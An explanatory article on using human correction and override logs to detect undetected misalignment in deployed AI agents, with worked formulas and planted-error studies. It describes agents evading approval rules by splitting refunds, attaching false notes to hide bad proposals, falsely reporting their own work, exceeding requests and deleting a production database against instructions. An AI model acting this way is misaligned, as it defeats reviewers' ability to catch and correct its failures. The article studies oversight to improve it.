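# Human corrections as an early warning of undetected AI misalignment in deployment

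## What is counted and what it is meant to predict

People routinely correct the deployed AI systems they work with. For example, a programmer stops a coding agent halfway through a task, or a claims handler rewrites a letter that a model drafted. Software logs many of these acts. Each logged act is an oversight signal, which is a record that a human corrected, edited, overrode, rejected, interrupted or reverted what an AI system did or proposed. A system's override rate is the share of its outputs that people override or reject, and its acceptance or approval rate is the remaining share. Companies can collect these figures from ordinary work with little extra effort, and some hope to use them as an early warning of failures that nobody has noticed yet.

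Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent, a model with tools that let it act on other software, to handle refunds. The agent proposes a decision, and an employee approves or changes it. Employees override 8% of the proposals in March and 3% in September. The manager must decide whether to let the agent pay small refunds without review. The agent may have improved, which would favor removing review, or the employees may have got used to it and stopped reading the proposals, which would favor keeping review. The override log could look the same in either case.

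The same pattern appeared in Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Unlike the retailer, Anthropic also had a second measure. The success rate on its staff's hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which gave the company a reason to prefer the favourable explanation. That evidence is weakened, however, because a Claude model judged which sessions had succeeded.

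### Kinds of oversight signal

Rejections made before an action runs leave the clearest record. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an interface for web-browsing agents in which users can edit the plan before it runs and must approve any irreversible action. A log of such decisions can record the proposal, the user's answer and the time, but not whether a user who approved had read the proposal. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose a common format for logging human decisions about agents' work, and they list approval without reading among the problems the format does not defend against. Once a user turns on automatic approval, the log also records no further rejections, whatever the agent proposes.

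An interruption occurs when someone stops the agent while it is working. The log records the time but often not the reason, and many of the reasons have nothing to do with a fault. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of them, people supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or excessive, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. Counting every interruption as a failure would therefore overstate the number of failures. Interruptions also require someone to be watching, so an agent that runs overnight may have none.

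Edits and reverts come after the agent has finished, and they are the hardest to log. Young (2026) points out in *Adoption Telemetry* that software can recognise this kind of override only by linking a later human action to an earlier output, and production systems often do not record that link. A programmer who fixes three lines in an editor, for example, may leave no trace in the agent's log. Even when an edit is logged, the log may not show what kind of correction it was. Shahid and colleagues separate two kinds that a plain count would combine, using a field that marks whether the human kept the agent's decision and improved its wording, or replaced the decision with another. They read many wording edits as a problem of delivery and many replacements as a problem of judgement.

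Escalation passes a case to someone with more authority or knowledge. A reviewer, the agent, or an automatic monitor can start it. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes a design in which monitors follow an agent's steps as it works, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or call a human. Only the human's response is strictly an oversight signal. The escalation itself records a doubt, so judging whether the output was bad requires knowing what the next person found. The number of escalations also depends on the agent's permissions. If a company forbids its agent to do anything difficult, every difficult task will go to a human, regardless of the quality of the agent's output.

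A complaint comes from a customer or another affected person, usually after review is over, and can reveal a failure that every reviewer missed. But the person has to notice the harm, suspect the system and know where to report it. Even specialists can struggle to find the right place. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology held with developers, deployers and evaluators. One participant did not know where to report bad model behaviour as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

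All of these signals leave out work in which nobody intervened. Young proposes that logs assign every piece of agent work to one of five outcomes: completed without review, reviewed and accepted, overridden, escalated, or abandoned midway. Young has not tested this scheme, but it would be useful because it separates the first two outcomes, which look identical in a log that contains only corrections.

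### Counts, rates and denominators

A count of corrections rises when people use a system more, even if nothing else changes. GitHub, whose Copilot assistant suggests code as programmers type, therefore reports the number of suggestions shown and accepted separately from the percentage accepted. The percentage is usually the better figure, but its usefulness depends on what the denominator counts.

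The retailer's override rate could have fallen from 8% to 3% because of the denominator alone. Shahid and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which humans review every output while an agent is on trial, but only some outputs once it is in production. Suppose the refund agent moved to production in June, and employees now review 375 of every 1,000 proposals. They still override 8% of those, or 30. If the dashboard divides 30 by all 1,000 proposals, it displays 3%. The agent has not improved and the employees are reading as carefully as before, but 625 proposals now go through without review.

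Counting developer pushback per session instead of per turn can also change which interface looks worse. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find episodes of pushback in 20,574 real coding sessions. They found 0.132 episodes per user turn (one message from the developer) when the agent ran inside a code editor and 0.051 when it ran from the command line. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five turns against three, and one in twenty runs to 59 turns or more, against 25 in editors. If the rates held at every length, a 59-turn command-line session would contain about three episodes and a three-turn editor session about 0.4. Ranking sessions by number of episodes would therefore draw attention to the command line, despite its lower rate per turn. Tang and colleagues add that the two groups differ in their agents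 and tasks, so neither measure isolates the effect of the interface.

The work an acceptance rate covers can change unintentionally. GitHub's dashboard charts exclude Copilot's command-line tool. When a team moves its harder work there, that work drops out of the numerator and the denominator, and the acceptance rate covers only the easier work that remains.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator changes before the failure it is supposed to predict, while a lagging indicator counts failures afterwards. The same log entry can be either, depending on which failures are being studied. When an employee rejects a bad refund, the agent has already failed, and the entry counts that failure. If a cluster of rejections in May comes before a run of bad refunds that slip through in June, the cluster was a leading indicator of the June failures. To establish this, an analyst needs a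 source other than June's rejections, such as an audit, to find the refunds that slipped through.

Few studies have such a source. Tang and colleagues come closest among the large log studies of coding agents. They found that when a session contained at least one episode of pushback, the next session in the same repository contained one with probability 0.519, compared with 0.336 otherwise. Pushback in one session therefore predicts pushback in the next, but a fussy developer or a difficult codebase would produce the same pattern. Because the outcome is again visible pushback, the result has no direct bearing on undetected failures, the bad outputs and actions that pass human review without correction.

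### Misalignment and ordinary error

Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from what a system's users or developers intend, as distinct from a lack of skill. An agent that adds up an invoice wrongly has made an ordinary error. If an agent told to get a supervisor's approval for any refund above $100 splits a $180 refund into two payments of $90, its behaviour is misaligned even though its arithmetic is correct.

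Correction logs mix misalignment with ordinary error. Tang and colleagues use the word misalignment more broadly, for any breakdown that becomes visible because the developer pushes back. Each of their 16,118 episodes can carry several labels. In 38% the agent violated an explicit constraint, in 23% it reported falsely on its own work, and in 10% it acted beyond what the developer had asked for. These are close to misalignment in the narrower sense, though a log seldom shows why the agent behaved as it did. Faulty code (18%) and malformed commands (3%) look more like ordinary error. Between early 2025 and April 2026, episodes became rarer per turn, but constraint violations and false self-reports grew as a share of them, which the overall rate would not show.

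False self-reports deserve special attention because reviewers often rely on the agent's own account when deciding whether to look further. In one session that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues observed, the agent's log listed three items as added to a food order, but the agent had added only two. The participant believed the log and didn't correct the agent, so a study that defines misalignment by pushback would exclude this case.

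### Why reviewers let bad outputs pass

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as a signal detection problem in which an overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to act on. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. A bad output becomes a logged correction only if all these conditions are met and the software records the result.

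Two well-known weaknesses, automation bias and alert fatigue, interfere with human oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes a close relative, automation complacency, which is the inattention that comes from trusting the automation. Alert fatigue is declining attention to warnings after many irrelevant ones. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), the outside reviewers of a Google DeepMind safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) count both among the predictable failures of human oversight, along with time pressure and manipulation by the model's outputs.

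Automation bias lowers the override rate, while alert fatigue can lower or raise it. An employee who is tired of an agent's permission requests will click approve, which lowers the rate. A doctor who is tired of a computer's drug warnings will dismiss them, which raises the rate because hospitals log each dismissal as an override.

### Three claims about the count

Practitioners have not agreed on what to monitor. Rao and colleagues quote a workshop participant who found it "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how." People who draw conclusions from correction data rely on one of three claims. Each claim needs different evidence, and any one can be wrong even if the others are right.

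The level claim is that more corrections mean more hidden failures, on the assumption that the errors people catch are a sample of the errors that exist. GitHub's *About Copilot usage metrics* makes a mild version of the reverse inference, taking a high acceptance rate as an indication that suggestions are relevant and useful. Readers would have to infer the absence of hidden faults themselves. Shahid and colleagues go somewhat further, saying that persistent overrides show where an agent diverges from human judgement. The difficulty with the level claim is that careful reviewers also make many corrections, and they let fewer failures through.

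The change claim is that a rise in corrections comes before failures. Because every team has its own habits, a jump from a team's usual level could be informative even if the level itself is not. GitHub advises administrators that a drop in acceptance may point to mismatched suggestions or friction in the workflow, and suggests checking configuration and software versions. This advice treats the drop as a symptom of an existing problem. Forecasting failures that nobody has seen would require more, and GitHub does not attempt it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) suggests monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which treats a sudden change as evidence about the operator.

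The silence claim is that few corrections mean the system is safe. It matters most in practice because companies can use it to justify removing review. Shahid and colleagues give a sample rule for granting an agent more independence, which includes a cap on the override rate. The rule also requires a minimum number of tasks, no critical incidents, no policy violations and a human signature, and they warn against treating overrides as ground truth. But incidents and violations are recorded only if someone or something detects them. Many deployments have little evidence besides human judgment. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues in which 74% of 86 deployed agent systems relied primarily on human evaluation.

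Young describes a case in which the silence claim fails. Agents complete work at a high rate, reviews become rarer, there are few escalations and no overrides, and defects reach production without anyone flagging them. Young concedes that the measuring scheme in the same paper would score this deployment more favourably than any other failure it considers. *READY or Not* (2026) offers a partial remedy, a method for evaluating agents together with their human reviewers, in which the reviewers' success rate is measured or, failing that, stated openly as an assumption. The retailer's manager has done neither, and so is deciding about refunds without the detection rate, the probability that an employee notices and acts on a bad proposal. The manager cannot work out that rate from logged overrides, however many there are, without some independent check on the proposals that employees approved.

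## The arithmetic linking corrections to missed failures

The retailer's manager wants to know how many bad refunds employees are approving, but the override log holds only the number they corrected. A short formula connects the two. Suppose the agent makes n proposals in a month, and a share e of them are bad (the failure rate). Employees correct a share d of the bad proposals, which is the detection rate, and a share f of the acceptable ones. Corrections of acceptable proposals are unneeded overrides, as when an employee misreads the refund policy and rejects a valid claim. The log will then contain

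corrections = n[e·d + (1 − e)·f],

while the number of undetected failures is

missed failures = n·e·(1 − d).

Suppose employees review 10,000 refund proposals a month and needlessly override 1% of the good ones. If 2% of the proposals are bad and employees catch half of them, they make 100 justified corrections and 98 unneeded ones, 198 in all, and miss 100 bad refunds. If 8% are bad and employees catch one in eight, they make 100 justified corrections and 92 unneeded ones, 192 in all, and miss 700 bad refunds. A manager who saw 198 corrections one month and 192 the next would probably conclude that nothing had changed, although seven times as many bad refunds were getting through.

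The manager observes one number, which depends on three that the manager does not know. Many combinations of the unknowns fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind will not narrow them down. Statisticians call this an identification problem. A log with 198 corrections is consistent with anything from no missed failures, if employees caught every bad proposal, to 9,802, if every proposal was bad and employees approved all the rest.

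A supervisor could recheck the 198 corrected proposals and find that 100 of them really were bad. That takes f out of the problem, and the number missed becomes

missed failures = caught failures · (1 − d)/d.

One hundred caught failures correspond to about 11 missed failures at a detection rate of 90%, 100 at 50% and 700 at 12.5%. Rechecking the corrections cannot show which rate is right, because all the missed failures are among the proposals that employees approved.

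### When more corrections mean more missed failures

The relation between corrections and missed failures can be positive, flat or negative, depending on which of the three unknowns is changing.

| Case (10,000 proposals) | e | d | f | Corrections | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | 1% | 198 | 100 |
| The agent gets worse | 4% | 50% | 1% | 296 | 200 |
| Employees override more acceptable proposals | 2% | 50% | 2% | 296 | 100 |
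| Employees read less carefully | 2% | 25% | 1% | 148 | 150 |
| The agent gets worse and employees read less carefully | 8% | 12.5% | 1% | 192 | 700 |

If only the failure rate changes, corrections and missed failures rise together, as long as employees override bad proposals more often than acceptable ones. Each extra correction comes with (1 − d)/(d − f) extra missed failures, where d is the detection rate and f is the unneeded-override rate. That ratio is about 1 when the detection rate is 50% and 7.6 when it is 12.5%. If only the detection rate changes, each extra correction means one fewer missed failure. If only the unneeded-override rate changes, the number of missed failures doesn't change. A jump from 198 to 296 corrections could therefore mean that twice as many bad refunds are getting through, or that the same number are getting through and employees are overriding more acceptable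 ones.

The claim that a rise in corrections comes before failures holds only if d and f stay roughly constant while e changes, and if the share of proposals that employees review and the agent's mix of work stay the same. Even then, the formula relates corrections to failures missed in the same month, so a rise in corrections gives advance warning only if the higher failure rate persists or the harm from the missed failures takes time to appear.

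A constant detection rate is hard to maintain, because a rise in failures can itself lower the rate even if employees are as careful as before. Suppose employees have time to work through only 100 bad proposals a month. If the failure rate doubles from 2% to 4%, they still catch 100, so the detection rate falls from 50% to 25%. Corrections fall slightly, from 198 to 196, while missed failures triple from 100 to 300.

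The level claim compares teams or systems with one another, so it depends on how much e and d differ between them. If the two vary independently and f is the same everywhere, teams that make more corrections per output tend to miss more failures when

Var(e)·[(d − f)(1 − d) − Var(d)] > e²·Var(d),

where e and d are now averages across teams and Var is the variance. Suppose the average failure rate is 2%, the average detection rate is 50%, f is 1%, and detection rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The relation is then positive only if failure rates have a standard deviation above about 0.9 percentage points. Below that, the teams with the most corrections are mostly the careful ones, and they tend to miss fewer failures. Research on hospital drug errors and on software faults gives some idea of which kind of variation dominates in practice.

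### Drug errors in hospital units

In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) found that better-led hospital units had more detected drug errors, although she had expected units with better leadership and teamwork to make fewer errors. For six months, trained investigators looked for errors in eight randomly chosen units at two urban teaching hospitals, using daily chart reviews, daily visits and confidential written reports. Separately, 159 nurses, physicians and pharmacists (55% of those asked) answered a survey about their unit. Detected errors ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. The error rate had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the quality of the nurse manager's coaching and 0.76 with members' ratings of their unit's performance.

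Edmondson's explanation was that members of well-led units were more willing to report errors. In the formula, this means that d differed between units and that a high count was partly a sign of good detection. Some other results fit this explanation. Adverse drug events that involved no human error did not correlate with the survey measures. The main association became slightly stronger after adjustment for how ill the patients were, so harder cases do not explain it. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error rates nor the survey, ranked the units by how openly staff discussed mistakes, and the ranking closely matched the error rates except for one unit. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said that the manager had made her feel "on trial".

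The most direct check was to split the errors by how investigators learned of them. Coaching had a correlation of 0.79 with errors found only through voluntary reports, and 0.31 with errors that also turned up in chart review, where willingness to report should matter less. Edmondson's explanation predicts this pattern, but with only eight units, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance. Nobody measured the errors that all the methods missed, so the study also cannot show that units with high counts had fewer of them. Edmondson acknowledged that actual errors are "confounded inextricably with detected errors".

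Later comparisons with other records of harm are suggestive at best. *Malpractice Claims and Incident Reporting* found that incident reports rose over time while malpractice claims fell, and attributed the rise to the spread of the reporting system. But the pandemic cut elective procedures over the same period, which could also have reduced claims. Regulators in England use incident reports to assess hospital safety (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015, *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*). If Edmondson is right, a regulator who treats a high count as a bad sign may penalise the hospitals whose staff are most willing to report.

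### Software faults before and after release

Unlike Edmondson, software engineers can count many of the failures that checking missed, because those failures come to light after release. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000), in *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, studied two releases of a telephone switching system. In each of 140 modules (separately built parts of the program) from one release and 246 from the next, they compared the faults testers found before release with those that appeared in site tests and the first year of use. Modules with no faults afterwards had contained 93% of the pre-release faults in the first release and 77% in the second. Fenton and Ohlsson concluded that the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest after it.

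Fenton and Neil (1999), in *Software Metrics and Risk*, explained the result by suggesting that most modules with many faults before release and few afterwards had been tested very well. How much customers use a module also matters, since faults in a module that never runs will never be found. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* concludes that a high density of pre-release faults is more likely to indicate extensive testing than poor quality.

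The 93% figure is weaker evidence for a negative relation than it looks. In the first release, a tenth of the modules contained all the post-release faults, so the other nine-tenths would have held about 90% of the pre-release faults even if the two kinds of fault were unrelated. The figure is still evidence against the assumption Fenton and Ohlsson set out to test, that modules with many faults before release will have many afterwards.

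That assumption did better, however, when other researchers repeated the analysis. *A replicated quantitative analysis of fault distributions in complex software systems* (Andersson and Runeson, 2007) covered three telecommunications projects, and *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenic, 2013) covered five releases of a switching product for mobile networks. Modules with no later faults contained between 13% and 36% of the pre-release faults in the three projects and between 2% and 26% in the five releases. The correlations are better evidence than these shares, because later faults were also spread over more of the modules in these systems, which by itself lowers the shares. Across the five releases, the correlation between a module's faults before and after release ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, though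 the post-release counts came only from site testing, not from customers' use. Andersson and Runeson suggested that some modules are central to the design and attract faults throughout their lives, which in the formula is a difference in e.

IBM's data show the same pattern. *"Tail Splitting" to Predict Failing Software Modules* (Chillarege and Santhanam, 2006) reports which of an operating system's more than 13,000 modules failed in the 30 months after release. Of the 19 modules in which testers had found serious defects in all three phases of testing, 74% failed. Among modules with serious defects in only one phase, between 13% and 35% failed, depending on the phase. Each phase tests the code in a different way, so serious defects in all three are more likely to reflect weak code than thorough testing.

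Differences in testing effort can still reverse the relation. Galinac Grbac and colleagues cite a study by Wu and colleagues of two projects by the same developers. In one project, the modules that had looked sound in testing made up 38.4% of all modules but contained 94.4% of the faults that appeared in use. The other project did not show this pattern, and Wu and colleagues attributed the difference to the amount of review and testing.

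Fenton and Neil tried to address the problem by including testing effort in the prediction. They built a Bayesian network, a model that links uncertain quantities through probabilities, and set those probabilities partly by expert judgement. For a complex module with heavy testing, moderate design effort and moderate use, in which testers had found 30 to 40 faults, the model predicts about 5 faults in operation. For a module with fewer than 10 faults in testing but 30 to 40 in operation, the model gives very light testing as the likely explanation. This illustrates how the inference should work, but a company can use it only if it knows how thorough its testing was. If a company has an override log but no measure of how carefully people reviewed the outputs, it cannot tell which of these patterns its data follow.

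### How many outputs it takes to see a change

Even if d and f stay constant, the override rate varies by chance from month to month, so a small rise is hard to distinguish from noise. Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size. Suppose the retailer wants 80% power to detect a rise in the override rate from 5% to 6%, using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. The number of proposals it needs in each period is approximately

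n = (1.96 + 0.84)²·[p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two override rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 to the 80% power. This comes to about 8,150 proposals before the change and another 8,150 after it. If employees catch half of the bad proposals and override 1% of the acceptable ones, the failure rate has by then risen from about 8.2% to 10.2%, and about 83 more bad refunds have got through than in the earlier period.

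A smaller deployment has to wait longer or accept that it can detect only larger rises. With 1,000 proposals a month, the retailer could reliably detect a rise from 5% only if the rate reached about 8.1% the next month. The formula also assumes that corrections are independent. Corrections often come in clusters, as Tang and colleagues found with developer pushback in coding sessions, and clustering usually raises the number of proposals needed.

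When failures are rare, the number of proposals needed to detect them becomes impractically large. Suppose an update causes the agent to send one refund in 10,000 to the wrong customer, and employees detect 13.6% of these cases, the rate measured in one experiment with planted errors. The new failure would raise the override rate by 0.00136 percentage points. Against a background rate of 5%, detecting that rise would take about 4 billion proposals in each period. In the second period, the agent would misdirect about 400,000 refunds, and employees would miss about 350,000 of them.

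Reading the corrections would work far better than counting them. At the same detection rate, employees catch a misdirected refund once in every 73,500 proposals on average. If the first employee to catch one recognises it as a new kind of failure and reports it, the retailer learns of the problem after about seven cases.

A plain count also gives every correction the same weight. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. One of the paper's examples of a deployment failure is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. An override rate would count a correction that stopped such an action the same as a change to the wording of a letter.

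### Failures that look acceptable

The calculations so far use one detection rate for all failures, but some failures give reviewers far fewer of the cues that Gaube and colleagues describe. When the agent splits a $180 refund to avoid needing a supervisor's approval, the employee sees two ordinary small refunds. If the employee cannot tell these from legitimate refunds, they will override both kinds equally often, and d will equal f.

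With an unneeded-override rate of 1%, that puts the detection rate at 1% as well. Setting d equal to f in the formula reduces it to

corrections = n·f,

and the failure rate disappears from it. The agent could split ten refunds a month or a thousand, and the expected number of corrections would be the same.

Corrections can even fall when an agent's failures become harder to see. At the starting point in the table, there are 200 bad proposals, 198 corrections and 100 missed failures. If the agent began attaching a false but convincing note to each bad proposal, saying that the customer had returned the goods, employees might override only 2 of the 200 bad proposals and, as before, 98 acceptable ones. Corrections would fall from 198 to 100, and missed failures would rise from 100 to 198. A manager who saw the override rate almost halve on a dashboard could easily take it for an improvement.

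For the same reason, a detection rate measured on one kind of error may be a poor estimate of the rate for another. Suppose that in one month the agent makes 150 arithmetic errors, of which employees catch 80%, and 50 split refunds, of which they catch 1%. Overall, they catch about 60% of the failures and miss about 80. Split refunds are a quarter of all failures but more than 60% of the missed ones. If the number of split refunds then doubles to 100, the number of corrections barely changes, but missed failures rise to about 130.

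## Experiments with planted errors

Experimenters can measure the detection rate directly by inserting bad outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch. The 13.6% used above for misdirected refunds comes from such an experiment, which Anthropic published in August 2026.

### Dangerous commands among routine prompts

Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the tool in a test environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the displayed text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They refused the dangerous command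 in 143 cases (13.6%), with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people rather than following the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not report how it chose when to swap in the dangerous command. If people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, they would account for part of the drop.

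Still, other researchers would expect a decline. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) call it "approval fatigue" in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that routine decisions encourage fast, habitual thinking, and that people do not easily switch to careful analysis in the middle of a task.

The 13.6% could be too low or too high for ordinary use. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were deleted, and some may have correctly assumed that the environment was safe. Developers whose own work is at risk might read more carefully. But they would not know that anyone was evaluating them, which could make them less careful.

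Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish a low figure, because it was defending its decision to make auto mode the default. In auto mode, an automated classifier approves or blocks most commands in place of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, an independent comment on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that people tire of confirming actions but points out that the classifier would still have let 11% through. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so the rate of unneeded overrides is unknown.

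The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers refused only six of those, about 5%. The numbers are small, but they suggest that commands that get past an automated check are also harder for people to spot. A person who reviews only what the classifier lets through may therefore have an even lower detection rate than 13.6%.

### Silent defects in code that passes its checks

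The dangerous commands in Anthropic's study were recognisable from the prompt itself. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied defects that take more work to find. They gave 36 Python programmers six short tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment pointed out the fault. In the last two, it contained a silent defect, which the checks did not expose. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

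One task was to add up each member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the total was not zero. Nine of 12 participants fixed this defect, but only one of 12 fixed a wrong comparison sign that merged back-to-back classes in a timetable. Across all tasks with usable results, participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The rate varied so much between defects that this average is a poor guide to what reviewers would do with a new one.

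Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners resolved 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks with an unresolved defect (79%). A company would therefore have learned little about which approvals to recheck by asking reviewers how sure they were. Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative, at least within one person's answers. Among 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the average thoroughness rating was 0.93 points higher for the task in which they caught the defect.

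Activity was also a poor guide. In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did something beyond running the compulsory checks, such as rerunning the example in the instructions or asking the agent to review its own work. They produced evidence that could have exposed the defect in only 35 tasks. In five of those they overlooked the evidence, and in four more they recognised the defect but failed to fix it. A log of these sessions would show a lot of reviewing and some attempted corrections that left the code broken.

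Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded typing, cursor movements, gaze and heart rate to see whether these could reveal a lapse in oversight. Typing speed, deletions and cursor travel did not distinguish resolved defects from missed ones, and neither gaze nor heart rate was reliable. Time on task and pauses in typing were more informative. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. They went without typing for 62% of the time when they resolved the defect and 43% when they did not. Some of the difference must come from the work of repairing the code once they had found the defect, so time on task may be a weaker warning sign than the gap suggests.

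Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between. A gap this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.046), and it remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that an obvious failure makes people more careful, and that a single success undoes the effect.

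But only six people produced those 11 results, and the explanation does not fit all the numbers. Participants resolved 39% of the silent defects that came before a visible failure. If their extra care had simply worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9.1%. Chance, or something about those six people, probably accounts for part of the gap. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

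Participants sometimes improved with repetition. They resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round of three tasks and 51% in the second. Between rounds, the researchers showed them how their solutions had performed, and one participant recalled suspecting "a trap" after learning of a failure. Anthropic's testers couldn't learn from a miss in this way because each encountered only one dangerous command. Most people who approve an agent's work also have little chance to learn from their mistakes, since they seldom find out which approvals were wrong.

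### Experts in their own field

Programmers in a laboratory may care less about the result than professionals who are accountable for their work. The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues (2025) tested 20 primary-care doctors. The doctors edited AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained an error. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor addressed all four. Ninety percent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

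Epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that the errors were either factual inaccuracies or potentially harmful omissions, and that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits. Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error, so for each faulty draft, between four and eight doctors changed the text but left the error in place. Counting every edit to a faulty draft as a detected error would give a detection rate of 55% to 65%, but the doctors fixed only 25% to 35% of the errors.

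Training people to use AI does not seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning, after adjustment, than doctors who saw the original recommendations. The trial measured the doctors' accuracy but not how many errors they noticed, so it gives no detection rate. The 14-point gap also probably understates the effect of a wrong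 recommendation, because half of the affected group's cases came with sound advice.

Experience helps more, but even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the AI was wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

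*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) is one of the few of these experiments that also measured how often reviewers objected to sound outputs. Twelve people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities and then saw an AI's scores, some of which the researchers had altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The reviewers disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. Conditions were favourable for catching errors, because the reviewers had already formed their own opinion of each video and had been told to check the AI's scores.

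Dong and colleagues summarise the reviewers' performance with an AUC of 0.77. This is the probability that a randomly chosen planted error received a lower agreement rating than a randomly chosen sound score. A value of 0.5 would be chance and 1 would be perfect. An AUC of 0.77 is less useful for monitoring when failures are rare, because most objections are then to sound outputs. Suppose reviewers object to 44% of bad outputs and 10% of sound ones, as they did here, and check 10,000 outputs, of which 2% are bad. They will object to 88 bad outputs and 980 sound ones, or 1,068 in all. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, they will object to 176 bad outputs and 960 sound ones, which raises the total by only about 6%, to 1,136.

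Those calculations use the reviewers' explicit ratings of agreement, which most companies do not collect. Changes to the reviewers' own scores were much less informative. Reviewers revised 21% of their scores after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a sound score.

### Rare failures

In most of these experiments, bad outputs were far more common than they would be in a system that a company considered ready for use. In the test of primary-care doctors, 4 of 18 drafts were faulty, and in the test of radiologists, 12 of 40 suggestions were. The detection rates are therefore probably higher than they would be in deployment, because people miss a target more often when targets are rare (the prevalence effect).

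Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated the effect in an artificial baggage-screening task. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. By the earlier formula, participants missed 0.08 targets for every one they caught in the first case and 0.43 in the second, nearly six times as many.

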